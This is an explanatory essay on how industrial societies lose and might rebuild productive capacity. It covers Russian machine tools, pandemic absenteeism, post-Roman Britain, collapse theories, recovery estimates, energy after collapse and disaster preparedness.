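Russian oil output fell from 516 million tonnes in 1990 to 307 million in 1995, then recovered to 488 million in 2008, according to Ivanov and Khomenko. The oil was still in the ground, foreign customers wanted it, and foreign companies would sell Russia the equipment to extract it.

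Other branches never recovered. Illarionov (2013), in *Industrial Catastrophe in Post-Soviet Russia*, compares output in March 2013 with January 1990. Gas was up 17 percent and metals were down only 7, but chemicals were down 50 percent and light industry, which includes clothing and shoes, was down 85. Some of this loss was not worth reversing, since shoppers preferred imported shoes. Dolinskaya (2002) similarly argues that some of the industrial plant Russia inherited was too outdated ever to be used again.

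The loss of machine tool production was more serious because every other kind of factory needs these machines, which cut and shape metal parts. Russia made 74,000 metal-cutting machine tools in 1990 and 18,000 five years later, according to *Russia's sanctions soft underbelly* (Aris, 2021). Output fell to 2,000 in 2009 and recovered only to about 4,400 by 2016. During those years, foreign makers were combining machine tools with personal computers, and Russian firms missed the change. The industry was already weak before the collapse. By 1983 the Soviet Union was importing computer-controlled tools on a large scale because its own were poor, according to a CIA assessment in C4ADS's *War Machine* (2024).

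Russian factories did not stop for lack of machine tools, because they bought them from abroad. Western sanctions have since given the government a strong reason to rebuild the domestic machine tool industry. C4ADS reports that Russian output of computer-controlled turning and machining centres rose from 147 in 2013 to 1,022 in 2021, and *Russia's machine and tool production growing fast on innovation forced by sanctions* (Aris, 2026) describes rapid growth since. Even so, 98.3 percent of the machine tools that Russians bought in 2024 were foreign, according to consultants' figures in *Russia Talks Self-Reliance, But 98% of Its Machine Tools Bought in 2024* (Litnarovych). That share is by number of machines rather than value, so many small, cheap imports may make the dependence look greater than it is. China and other countries outside the sanctions replaced the Western suppliers quite quickly,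 as *The machine tool industry of Russia at a time of war* (Cooper, 2024) explains.

Russia has more than 140 million people, good engineers and a large income from oil, yet more than thirty years after the Soviet collapse it still imports most of its machine tools. For most of that time it had little reason to make its own. If no country could export machine tools, countries would try much harder to make them, but in the meantime they would lack the imports that kept Russian factories running.

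### A pandemic that empties the workplaces

Most of the skilled workers who left Russian factories were still alive, and some could have gone back. A severe pandemic would kill some workers and frighten others into staying home, which is how the grid starts to fail in Denkenberger and colleagues' scenario.

Covid-19 was a mild test of that scenario. At the peak of the Omicron wave in January 2022, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 3.6 million American workers off sick, a record but only a little over 2 percent of people with jobs. Sickness absence among National Health Service staff in England reached 6.2 percent in April 2020 and 6.7 percent in January 2022.

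Some workplaces suffered much worse than the national average. At a pork plant in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, about a quarter of the roughly 3,600 employees caught the virus in the spring of 2020, and the owner closed the plant for several weeks. By the end of April, outbreaks like this one had cut the number of cattle and pigs slaughtered in the United States to about 40 percent below the previous year's level. By mid-June the industry was almost back to normal.

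Output can fall suddenly because a team needs a minimum number of people. Suppose a power company has ten trained control-room operators and needs seven to cover every shift. If each operator has a 10 percent chance of being absent, the company has enough operators 99 percent of the time. If the chance is 40 percent, it has enough only 38 percent of the time. American planners assumed in 2006 that 40 percent of staff might be absent for about two weeks at the height of a bad influenza pandemic. Real absences would cluster, because operators share a room and infect one another.

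Fear might keep more people from work than illness does. In a 2006 study by Ran Balicer and colleagues, nearly half of the Maryland public health workers surveyed said they would probably not report for duty in an influenza pandemic. Most health workers did turn up during Covid-19, so such surveys may overstate absence. But Covid-19 killed relatively few people of working age, and more workers might have stayed home if it had killed one in five of them.

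Some diseases are most dangerous to the workers a society most needs. The Ebola epidemic of 2014–15 killed about 0.1 percent of Liberia's population but about 8 percent of its doctors, nurses and midwives, according to David Evans and colleagues in *The Lancet Global Health*. Deaths from an airborne disease would be less concentrated among medical staff, but people who cannot work from home, such as refinery crews and lorry drivers, would still be at greater risk.

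Past pandemics did less economic damage than their death tolls might suggest. The influenza of 1918–20 killed about 2 percent of the world's people, and Robert Barro, José Ursúa and Joanna Weng estimate that it cut GDP by about 6 percent in a typical country. The Black Death killed nearly half the people of England in about three years from 1348, but England kept its crafts, and wages rose because each survivor had more land and tools.

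It is unclear how far that reassurance applies to an industrial country. Most people in medieval England were farmers, so after half of them died, plenty of people still knew the work, and a village could feed itself while the next one was in chaos. In a modern country, a few hundred specialists may run the national grid. If a pandemic killed 30 percent of them, the rest could train replacements over a year or two, but only if the grid and food supplies survived the first few months of fear. Economic models are little help here. *End time economics* points out that they usually treat population as fixed, although deaths would probably be among the most important economic effects of a catastrophe.

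Marco Marani and colleagues (2021) used four centuries of epidemics to estimate that a pandemic as deadly as that of 1918 has a 0.3 to 1.9 percent chance of occurring each year. A pandemic would have to be much deadlier than that to shut down industry, and there is no record from which to estimate how often one occurs.

### Pottery and building in post-Roman Britain

After 1991, Russians could buy goods they no longer made. People in fifth-century Britain also lost industries, but for a long time they mostly went without the products.

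In the fourth century, even modest households in Britain used well-made pots from large kilns in places such as Oxfordshire and the New Forest. The towns had stone and brick buildings, and people paid with coins. Roman rule ended around 410. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that the pottery industry disappeared within a few decades, and the potter's wheel disappeared from Britain for almost three hundred years. Builders also stopped working in brick and mortared stone. The monk Bede recorded that when the nobleman Benedict Biscop founded a monastery at Monkwearmouth in the 670s, he had to bring masons and glassmakers from Gaul, in what is now France.

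None of these pottery techniques was especially difficult, but a specialist potter needs many customers, and those customers need money and safe roads. In the early fifth century the Roman Empire stopped sending new coins to Britain and stopped paying the soldiers and officials who had spent them. A potter who could sell only to neighbours had to farm to eat, and a part-time potter had little reason to build a large kiln or take on apprentices. Without apprentices, the techniques disappeared within a generation or two. Something similar happened to Russia's machine tool industry, except that Britain's potters lost their buyers permanently.

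The break was less sudden than Ward-Perkins's account implies. Archaeologists have dated a mosaic at Chedworth, a villa in Gloucestershire, to after 424, by which time craftsmen were thought to have stopped making mosaics. Sediment from Aldborough in Yorkshire suggests that people kept smelting lead and iron well into the sixth century. Archaeologists find pots and stone walls far more easily than wooden buildings and leather, so they may underestimate what people made after 410. But wheel-made pottery did disappear, and the evidence for that is strong because broken pots last almost indefinitely.

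### How many people a technique needs

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of why small groups lose techniques. Each member of a group has some level of skill, and each new learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners, through luck or a good idea, do better. In a larger group, it is more likely that somebody does better than the old master. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

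Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

- Δ*z* is the change in average skill.
- *α* is how far a typical copy falls short of the best person's skill, which is larger for difficult techniques.
- *β* is how much the copies vary.
- *N* is the number of people learning from one another.

Skill improves if Δ*z* is positive and decays if it is negative. Setting Δ*z* to zero gives the smallest group that can keep a technique:

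*N*\* = exp(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

About 83 people are enough for an easy technique with *α*/*β* equal to 5, while a harder one with *α*/*β* equal to 9 needs about 4,500. These values are only illustrations, but the number of people needed rises exponentially with difficulty.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about ten thousand years ago, and when Europeans arrived it had perhaps 4,000 people and one of the simplest toolkits anthropologists have recorded. Archaeological digs show that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but their descendants stopped doing both. In the example above, a population of 4,000 would slowly lose the harder technique, while the much larger mainland population would keep it.

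Critics doubt that the Tasmanians lost anything they needed. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that their simple tools suited the way they lived, and that hunter-gatherers' toolkits vary more with their environment than with their numbers. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that neither the archaeological nor the anthropological evidence shows that population size explains changes in technology. The model also assumes that learners can tell who the best practitioner is and have access to that person, which is not always true.

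Other studies support Henrich's general idea. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten societies in Oceania and found that the larger ones had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex tools. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people learn to make arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups kept the skills better. These studies are weak evidence for predictions about industry, but it is reasonable to think that a technique is less likely to be lost when more people practise it.

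For a modern industry, the relevant *N* is probably the number of people in the trade, which may be tiny, rather than the world's population. Written instructions lower *α* by making copies more accurate. But if only 200 people can make a particular valve, a pandemic or a bankruptcy could still leave too few to preserve the skill.

Estimates of how many people an industrial society needs differ enormously because they measure different things. Jean-Marc Salotti calculated in 2020 that 110 settlers could survive on Mars, but they would arrive with advanced equipment and make only simple things themselves. The novelist Charles Stross guessed in 2010, based on the number of specialised jobs, that keeping up today's technology would take about a hundred million people. Russia's record with machine tools suggests that even this might not be enough in practice, since no country of any size now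 makes everything it uses. Older technology needs fewer people. Great Britain had about 21 million people in 1851, when it was the leading industrial country, though it imported all its cotton and some of its food.

### A material the United States forgot how to make

Fogbank is the code name for a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. Around 2000, the government decided to refurbish one type of warhead and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

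Engineers built a new plant and followed the surviving records, but the new material did not work properly. According to an account published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which the modern supplier's cleaning process removed. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered. The problems cost $69 million and delayed the warheads.

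Nobody had ever known about the impurity in Fogbank, so it was not even tacit knowledge. An old production process can depend on accidents like this, which persist unnoticed while the plant keeps running. The same is probably true of chip factories. Fogbank also gives some reason for optimism, because engineers recovered the process within a few years, but they had money, laboratories and samples of the original material, and after a collapse they might have none of these.

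### Why complex societies collapse

The best-known general theory of collapse is Joseph Tainter's, from *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Tainter defines collapse as a rapid loss of social and political complexity, such as specialised jobs, officials and layers of government, within a few decades. Societies add complexity to solve problems, for example by raising an army or digging canals. They try the easiest solutions first, so each addition takes more resources and achieves less. Eventually a society uses so much of its resources to maintain itself that it has no reserve left for an invasion or a bad harvest, and people may decide they are better off without the state.

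Rome is Tainter's main example. Its early conquests paid for themselves with plunder, but later emperors had to defend long frontiers with tax money. When taxes fell short, they put less silver in their coins. The main silver coin went from almost pure under Augustus to less than 5 percent silver by the late 260s. But the western empire lasted two more centuries, which illustrates a weakness of the theory. Nobody has a good measure of complexity or its returns, so it is hard to tell in advance when a society has too much.

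Luke Kemp blames inequality more than the burden of complexity. *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which draws on more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, argues that states typically began when a few people gained control of stored grain, weapons and land. Their rulers took more and more for themselves and fought one another for status. This left ordinary people poorer and less willing to defend the state, and institutions too corrupt to deal with a crisis. In this account, a drought or an invasion then brings down the weakened society.

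If Tainter is right, a society with global supply chains is vulnerable because they are expensive to maintain, even if its government is fair. Kemp's theory implies that fairer government would make the same supply chains safer. The histories are not enough to show which theory is right, because states usually became more unequal as they became more complex.

A state's age may also affect its risk of collapse. Kemp earlier calculated that a sample of ancient civilisations lasted about 340 years on average. The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman had found that an empire's risk of falling did not depend on its age. Marten Scheffer, Kemp and others (2023) used a larger set of states and found that the risk rises over the first two centuries and then levels off. Neither pattern helps much in predicting the fate of modern industry, which has existed for only about 250 years and does not belong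 to a single state.

### Most collapses were partial

Many archaeologists object to the word "collapse". The Maya abandoned many of their southern lowland cities in the ninth century, but other Maya states survived until the Spanish conquest, and millions of Maya live in Mexico and Central America today. The eastern half of the Roman Empire outlived the western half by almost a thousand years. In such cases a government fell and the big building projects ended, but most people kept farming. Some may have been better off, and Kemp cites skeletal evidence that people grew taller after Rome fell.

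This reply is more convincing about survival than about technique. The people of post-Roman Britain survived, but without good pots, and the craftsmen who brought back stone building came from a place where the skill had never died out. Russia after 1991 also depended on outsiders to supply its machine tools and buy its oil. Tainter thought a modern country could hardly collapse alone, because its neighbours would prop it up or take it over, so the next real collapse would have to be worldwide.

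Kemp expects such a collapse to be much worse for ordinary people than earlier collapses were. Ancient farmers could walk away from a failing state and still feed themselves. Most people in rich countries have never grown a crop, and the farms that feed them need diesel and fertiliser from industries that would be failing.

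## Rebuilding industry after a near-total collapse

When Benedict Biscop needed masons in the 670s, he brought them from Gaul. After a catastrophe that killed most people and ended industry everywhere, no country would have skilled workers to send. The survivors would have ruins, books and their own memories. If rebuilding took longer than a lifetime, most of the rebuilders would never have seen a working factory. Rebuilding would be this hard only if every country lost its industry, because one surviving industrial state could probably restore its own production within years or decades and then trade with everyone else.

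The researcher Luisa Rodriguez wrote the most detailed attempt to estimate how long rebuilding would take. She worked on it in 2019 and 2020, supervised by Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a book about restarting civilisation. More than two years later she published it as a rough draft, with a warning that parts were probably substantially wrong. By then she thought it somewhat more likely than when she wrote it that humanity would never recover. Her main reason was that extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and could last for hundreds of thousands of years.

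### Who would be left

In a companion essay, Rodriguez considers catastrophes that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 percent of people, the last of which would leave about 800,000 alive. She thinks humanity would probably survive all three. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and a small population could live for some time on the food and goods that the dead left behind.

She also argues that scattered groups are unlikely to die out together. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45 percent, but it is hard to believe that a group that large would have such poor odds. The assumption of independence is weak, since a long winter or a new disease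 could strike many groups at once. Rodriguez acknowledges that this would make her calculation too optimistic. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

### Running history again

Rodriguez starts her account of the long recovery from a pessimistic case in which people have lost farming as well as industry. She expects farming to return quickly if the climate allows it, because people in several regions invented it separately after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago.

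Industrialisation is harder to judge because it happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Some historians think Song China came close. Between 960 and 1127 the Chinese had printing, blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, but growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Others think Britain had an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention. The single case is weak evidence either way, because British methods spread too fast for anyone else to industrialise independently.

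Rodriguez treats industrialisation as an event with the same small chance of happening each year. The probability that it happens within *t* years of the start of farming is then

1 − exp(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the average wait. Her best guess for *m* is 10,000 years, roughly how long it took the first time. In nine histories out of ten, the wait would be between 500 and 30,000 years. She describes this as a world in which half of all histories would have industrialised by now, although an average of 10,000 years actually implies 63 percent. In her pessimistic case Britain was lucky, only a tenth of histories would have industrialised by now, and the average wait is about 90,000 years.

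### What would be different the second time

Rodriguez then estimates how much faster or slower people would move than their ancestors did.

| Factor | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and physical remains | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
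| All factors multiplied together | about 3 to 90 times |

Dividing the average waits by these speeds gives 100 to 3,700 years in the best-guess case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic one.

Survivors would have engines, generators and scrap metal that early farmers lacked. Toolmakers took two or three centuries to perfect the first precise metal screw threads, but a survivor who found one good screw could use it to cut many more. During the war in Bosnia, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators. But miners have already taken most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur and much of the best fuel. Chemists can also get sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral, but this is harder.

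The world has about 2.6 million libraries. About 80,000 of them are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books there could last for centuries, but books do not teach everything. The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore himself, and it worked for thirty seconds, according to Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*. A machinist in the 1980s had more success, building a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in 2022 that books in ordinary libraries explain how people make things now but leave out the simpler steps needed to reach those methods.

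At 2.2 percent a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, a population grows tenfold in about a century. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris 2021) reports Rodriguez's estimate that people growing at the pace of earlier farming societies would need about 240 years. That looks too quick as a general rule. Between the Roman era and 1700, world population grew by less than 0.1 percent a year on average, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes more than 2,300 years. Survivors should grow faster than that, because they would have plenty of empty land and would know about germs. But the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue in *Depopulation and Longtermism* that population growth is not automatic, and that technical progress depends on it.

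**Institutions and values.** Rodriguez expects property rights, markets and the scientific method to outlast most technology. She calls this view very speculative, but it affects her answer far more than any other factor. Without this factor, the combined speed is between 0.5 and 9 times, and the best-guess recovery takes 1,100 to 18,000 years. She also justifies her figure for it by asking how much faster progress in the Middle Ages would have been if people had understood the scientific method. That understanding is a kind of knowledge, so she may be counting part of the same advantage twice.

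**Knowing that industry is possible.** Rodriguez allows for survivors disliking technology, but doubts that every group would reject it for centuries. She does not separately count the advantage of knowing what to aim for. One reader of the draft thought this advantage mattered enormously, because the ancients mostly had no idea what to invent. The reader argued that a ruler who knew cannon and aircraft were possible would have paid people to build them. The reader guessed that survivors would take about 100 years to reach the level of ancient Athens and another 100 to reach industry.

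Another reader suggested comparing survivors with poor countries that caught up quickly in the twentieth century. Those countries could train engineers abroad and import machines, as Russia still imports its machine tools, but survivors would have nobody to buy from. Rebuilding in two centuries is therefore possible if the books and the habit of reading them survive, but it is closer to a best case than a typical one.

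### How much coal is left

Industry also needs a lot of energy, and people have already burned the fuel that was easiest to reach. Dartnell (2015), in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, considered a society with no fossil fuels left. He later told 80,000 Hours that this was an assumption, suited to a collapse a century or two from now or to survivors who live far from a mine. In his view, little easily reached oil remains today, but plenty of coal is still near the surface, especially in China and Russia.

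The world has an estimated one trillion tonnes or so of proved coal reserves, and miners now dig up about 9 billion tonnes a year. The reserve estimates are fairly uncertain. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016) note in *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* that geologists cut their estimates by two-thirds over two decades. For the United States alone, estimates vary 200-fold depending on the definition, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Coal reserves*.

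A small population would need so little coal that the uncertainty hardly matters at first. If 1 percent of today's people survived and used coal at today's rate per person, they would burn 90 million tonnes a year. The North Antelope Rochelle open-cast mine in Wyoming produced about that much in 2018, which Rodriguez notes was double Britain's entire output in 1850.

Getting the coal out would be harder than that comparison suggests. London Review of Books' *More and More and More* points out that the giant Wyoming pits run on vast supplies of diesel. Their machines strip away tens of metres of rock to reach the coal. In 1850 Britain needed roughly 200,000 miners to dig half as much. Wyoming coal also makes poor coke, the hard, nearly pure carbon that blast furnaces burn. Survivors nearby could heat boilers with it but would need another fuel to smelt iron.

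### Iron from charcoal

Before coke, ironmakers used charcoal, which is wood heated with little air until mostly carbon remains. The woodland needed to supply them indefinitely is

*A* = *M* × *c* × *w* / *g*

- *A* is the area of woodland in hectares.
- *M* is the iron made each year, in tonnes.
- *c* is the charcoal needed for each tonne of iron, in tonnes.
- *w* is the dry wood needed for each tonne of charcoal, in tonnes.
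- *g* is the dry wood that a hectare grows each year, in tonnes.

A decent traditional furnace uses about 1 tonne of charcoal per tonne of iron (*c*), simple kilns use about 5 tonnes of wood per tonne of charcoal (*w*), and ordinary temperate woodland grows about 5 tonnes of wood per hectare each year (*g*). Making one tonne of iron a year therefore takes about one hectare of woodland. Britain made about 2 million tonnes in 1850, so replacing its coke with charcoal would have taken about 2 million hectares, an area about the size of Wales. The world now makes about 1.3 billion tonnes a year, which would take nearly a third of its forests.

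For 82 million survivors, 1 percent of today's population, charcoal would be enough to smelt the iron they need. Matching today's output of about 160 kilograms of iron per person would take 13 million hectares of woodland, about the area of England. With fast-growing eucalyptus and better kilns and furnaces, the area might be only a tenth as large. Brazil already makes some of its steel with charcoal from eucalyptus.

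Survivors would also have perhaps 30 billion tonnes of steel in old buildings, vehicles and machines. Melting scrap takes much less fuel than smelting ore, and Dartnell regards even badly rusted steel as a rich ore.

Charcoal could not support a large and rich population. The average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year, counting all fuels. A tonne of dry wood holds about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, so if a hectare grows 5 tonnes a year, each person would need 1.6 hectares of woodland. Eight billion people would need almost all the land outside Antarctica. Dartnell expects forests to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two, giving the first generations plenty of wood. As the population grew, trees would compete with crops for land. That happened in Elizabethan England, where rising wood prices pushed people towards coal.

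### Wind, water and heat

Water and wind could supply much of the rest. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a little more than one European's total energy use. Dartnell imagines people combining medieval millwork with magnets and copper wire, which would be easy for anyone who knew how a generator works. He doubts that they could skip straight to solar panels, because these need silicon almost as pure as that in chips.

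Heat is the main difficulty. Mirrors can concentrate sunlight to boil water but struggle to reach the temperature of a blast furnace, according to an extract from Dartnell in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015). A very hot electric heater tends to destroy itself along with the material it is melting, whereas fuel is meant to be burned, according to Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit*. Electric arc furnaces already melt scrap steel, so a town beside a large dam could do some of this work if it had a strong power supply and graphite electrodes.

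Advanced Science News' *Would a fossil fuel free industrial revolution have been possible* is more hopeful. By the late 1800s people had waterwheel generators, electric motors and carriages that ran on lead-acid batteries, so cleaner technology might have spread if coal had not been so cheap. But the people who made those motors and batteries already had coal-fired industry to supply the iron and copper, which weakens the argument.

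Dartnell's answer to whether people could industrialise without fossil fuels was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". He thought the best option was wood for heat and renewable sources for electricity, with a population small enough for forests to supply the wood it needed. People would also still need to know how to build efficient turbines and engines. Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016) reprints a passage in which he wonders whether anyone would test wasteful early steam engines without cheap coal. The first engines mostly pumped water out of coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. Survivors with drawings of an efficient engine could skip that stage.

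### Optimists and doubters

The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022), is among the optimists, and cited Dartnell's essay as the only other detailed treatment of recovery he knew. But he is much less confident about a world that has used up its fossil fuels, so he wants people to stop burning coal soon, partly so that later generations have some if they need to rebuild. He has also suggested buying a mine to keep its coal in the ground, an idea that *Should we buy coal mines?* examines.

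Expensive energy could prevent recovery, not just delay it. For most of history, when farmers grew more food, the population grew until people were about as poor as before. Britain escaped this pattern because its output grew faster than its population for generations. If fuel and minerals cost more the second time, output might grow too slowly to stay ahead of population, and a farming society could stay poor for as long as it lasted. A reader of Rodriguez's draft raised this possibility and suggested other obstacles, including a disease that prevented dense settlement and a less stable climate than that of the last 10,000 years.

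This argument is plausible, but it holds only if energy stays hard to obtain everywhere. A few river valleys with good dams, forests and surface coal might be enough to start an industrial region, which people elsewhere could then copy.

### If it happens more than once

A society that rebuilt would eventually regain the power to destroy itself. A simple model of this has three probabilities:

- *a* is the chance that survivors keep farming or take it up again.
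- *b* is the chance that their descendants industrialise.
- *s* is the chance that the new industrial society reaches lasting safety before it collapses again. Some writers take safety to mean self-sustaining settlements on other planets.

The chance of one successful recovery is *r* = *a* × *b*. With probability *rs*, people recover and reach safety. With probability *r*(1 − *s*), they recover and then collapse, which puts them back at the start. The chance *P* of ever reaching safety therefore satisfies *P* = *rs* + *r*(1 − *s*)*P*, which gives

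*P* = *rs* / (1 − *r*(1 − *s*))

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.95, so *r* is about 0.9, and *s* is 0.5. Then *P* is 0.45/0.55, or about 82 percent. The chance of failing to recover from any one collapse is about 10 percent, but the chance of never reaching safety is about 18 percent.

In this sum, the tenth recovery is no harder than the first. If each collapse cut *r* by a fifth, from 0.9 to 0.72 to 0.58 and so on, *P* would fall to about 67 percent. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or perhaps a few times, but is much less sure about many times. Forests would regrow, and a lot of metal would stay in the ruins, but burned coal would be gone, and rain washes used phosphate fertiliser into rivers and the sea. The cause of the collapse would matter too, since a pandemic would leave later generations more to work with than a nuclear war that burned the cities. All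 these probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has the data to calculate real ones.

### Ten simulated futures

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate ten imagined futures over 1,000 years, 200 times each. They wanted to know what share of the time a civilisation is active, partly because astronomers looking for signals from other planets could detect only active civilisations.

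Each simulated society has a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out, or earlier if a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology, stays inactive for a set number of years, and restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

Seven of the ten societies collapse in every run. The table shows a selection, including the three that usually or always avoid collapse.

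| Scenario | Years until the first stock runs out | Average number of collapses | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 240 | 6.6 | 38% |
| Restoration | 267 | 7.5 | 57% |
| Ouroboros | 615 | 2 | 87% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 692 | 1.5 | 91% |
| Transhumanism | 25,000 | none in two-thirds of runs | 99% |
| Golden Age and Out of Eden | never | 0 | 100% |

A simple calculation nearly reproduces some of these results. The Ouroboros society begins with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after 615 years. It is inactive for 70 years, then restarts with 35 percent of its original stock, which lasts another 215 years. It collapses again in year 900 and is inactive for another 70 years. In total, it is inactive for 140 of the 1,000 years and active for 86 percent of them, compared with 87 percent in the simulations. The two societies that never collapse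 cannot do so, because they use no resources and face no disasters.

Blanco and colleagues say their recovery values are assumed rather than observed, so the collapse of seven out of ten simulated futures does not mean a 70 percent chance of collapse. Every society in the model recovers after its delay, so the simulations cannot estimate the chance of a permanent loss. Losing technology has almost no effect on the results because societies in the model do not need technology to recover. In reality, the loss of knowledge is one of the main reasons to fear that recovery might fail.

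The simulations are more useful for comparing assumptions. How fast a society uses resources and what fraction it gets back after a collapse usually matter most, and their effect can be abrupt. The Ouroboros society collapses three times if it gets back 15 percent or less, twice at 20 to 50 percent, and once at 60 percent. This partly reflects the model's design, in which running out of resources is the only internal cause of collapse.

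### The chance of a permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone estimating recovery must state what the estimate is conditional on. The estimates here all assume that the collapse has already happened.

Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 percent. Her figures match a race between two chance events, with industry returning after an average of *T* years and a natural disaster such as an asteroid or a supervolcano killing everyone with probability *q* each year. The chance that industry returns first is

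1 / (1 + *qT*)

If *T* is 30,000 years and *q* is 1 in 870,000, the result is 97 percent. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) based that rate on how long the genus *Homo* has existed. They also used the 200,000-year record of our own species to estimate that the yearly risk was almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. With the same *T*, those two rates give 32 and 74 percent.

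More seriously, this formula makes recovery certain for any population that lives long enough. It leaves out the possibility that people survive for a million years but never industrialise, because the climate is too hot, fuel is too scarce or farmers stay too poor. A 10 percent chance of such a permanent obstacle would lower Rodriguez's estimate from 97 percent to about 87 percent.

Other people's guesses allow for a failed recovery. The reader who worried about expensive energy thought a catastrophe of this kind would reduce humanity's long-term potential by about 10 percent, including the effects of worse values as well as failed recovery. An informal costing of the coal-mine idea assumed a 5 percent chance that industry would never return, and estimated that doubling the remaining fossil fuel would reduce that risk by only a twentieth.

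An estimate of 5 or 10 percent seems more reasonable than Rodriguez's lowest estimate of one in 10,000. But there has been only one industrial revolution and no worldwide collapse, so the evidence cannot rule out 1 percent or 30 percent. Long-lasting warming could change the estimate most, because losing a climate suitable for crops would affect every group of survivors at once, and preserved knowledge could not replace that climate.

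## Preparing to restore capacity

Rebuilding industry after a full collapse could take centuries. Work that would shorten the recovery is easiest to do beforehand, while factories and telephones still function. This work builds recovery capacity, which is worth having because diplomacy can fail to prevent a war and nobody can prevent a solar storm. Much of it also helps whatever the cause. For example, people in a city without food deliveries need much the same help whether a solar storm, a nuclear pulse or a computer virus stopped the trucks.

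Very little money goes into preparing to restore industrial capacity. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), whose researchers built several of the models of nuclear war and blackouts, ran short in 2025. Denkenberger's *ALLFED emergency appeal* asked donors for $800,000 so that the group could avoid halving its budget. By November it had halved its team and programmes anyway (JuanGarcia, 2025, *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience*). Most funders of work on global catastrophes had moved to AI safety and to biological risks from AI.

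### Chance, loss and share saved

The expected benefit of being prepared for one year is

*V* = *p* × *L* × *m*

- *p* is the chance that the disaster happens in that year.
- *L* is the loss if it happens.
- *m* is the share of the loss that preparation removes.

Suppose a country of 50 million people has a 0.1 percent chance each year of a blackout that would kill 5 million. If a plan for food and water would save a tenth of those 5 million, *V* is 0.001 × 5,000,000 × 0.1, or 500 lives a year. At $20 million a year, the plan costs $40,000 per life. If it saved only a hundredth, it would cost $400,000 per life, far below the $13 million or so that American regulators are willing to spend to prevent one death. The figures for the country and the plan are invented, but they show why a cheap plan can be worthwhile even when nobody knows *p* or *m* to within a factor of ten.

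The same formula applies to prevention. Cutting *p* by a tenth saves as many lives on average as cutting the death toll by a tenth, so the choice depends on which costs less. A plan that works whatever the cause has an advantage when there are several possible causes. If storms, cyberattacks and nuclear pulses were equally likely to cause the blackout, shielding that worked only against storms would leave two-thirds of the danger, while the food plan would help in all three cases. Prevention and the food plan also reduce each other's value. If better shielding halved the chance of a blackout, the food plan would save half as many lives on average.

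### Food without sunlight or without industry

In a nuclear winter, sunlight would be too weak for normal crops. ALLFED's researchers recommend seaweed, cold-tolerant and greenhouse crops, protein from microbes and meat from grazing animals such as deer, according to Analyst News' *We're not ready for a nuclear winter*. After a long blackout, crops would still get enough sunlight, but farmers would have no fertiliser or diesel. The remedies for those shortages are the legumes, ash fertiliser and draught animals that Cole and colleagues studied.

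*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) examines the most extreme published scenario, in which all crops die at once and never grow again, and the United States has to cope without trade but with its industry undamaged. The best option in the paper is a kind of bacteria that feeds on natural gas. Companies already grow these bacteria in tanks to make animal feed. Feeding every American this way would take about $530 billion of new factories, 16 percent of the country's natural gas output and 6 percent of its electricity. Growing crops under lamps would take almost seven times the electricity the country generates.

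The plants for growing edible bacteria would have to be finished before the stored food ran out. Food stores are lowest in September, just before the maize and soybean harvests, when they would last 21 to 22 months if Americans cut waste, ate 2,100 kilocalories a day and stopped giving grain to animals and ethanol plants. In December they would last almost 70 months. Richards thinks the country could probably finish the plants in time even after a September disaster, but with little room for error, so having engineering designs ready could determine whether it succeeds. The bacteria would not supply complete nutrition, and other countries have far smaller food stores relative to their populations.

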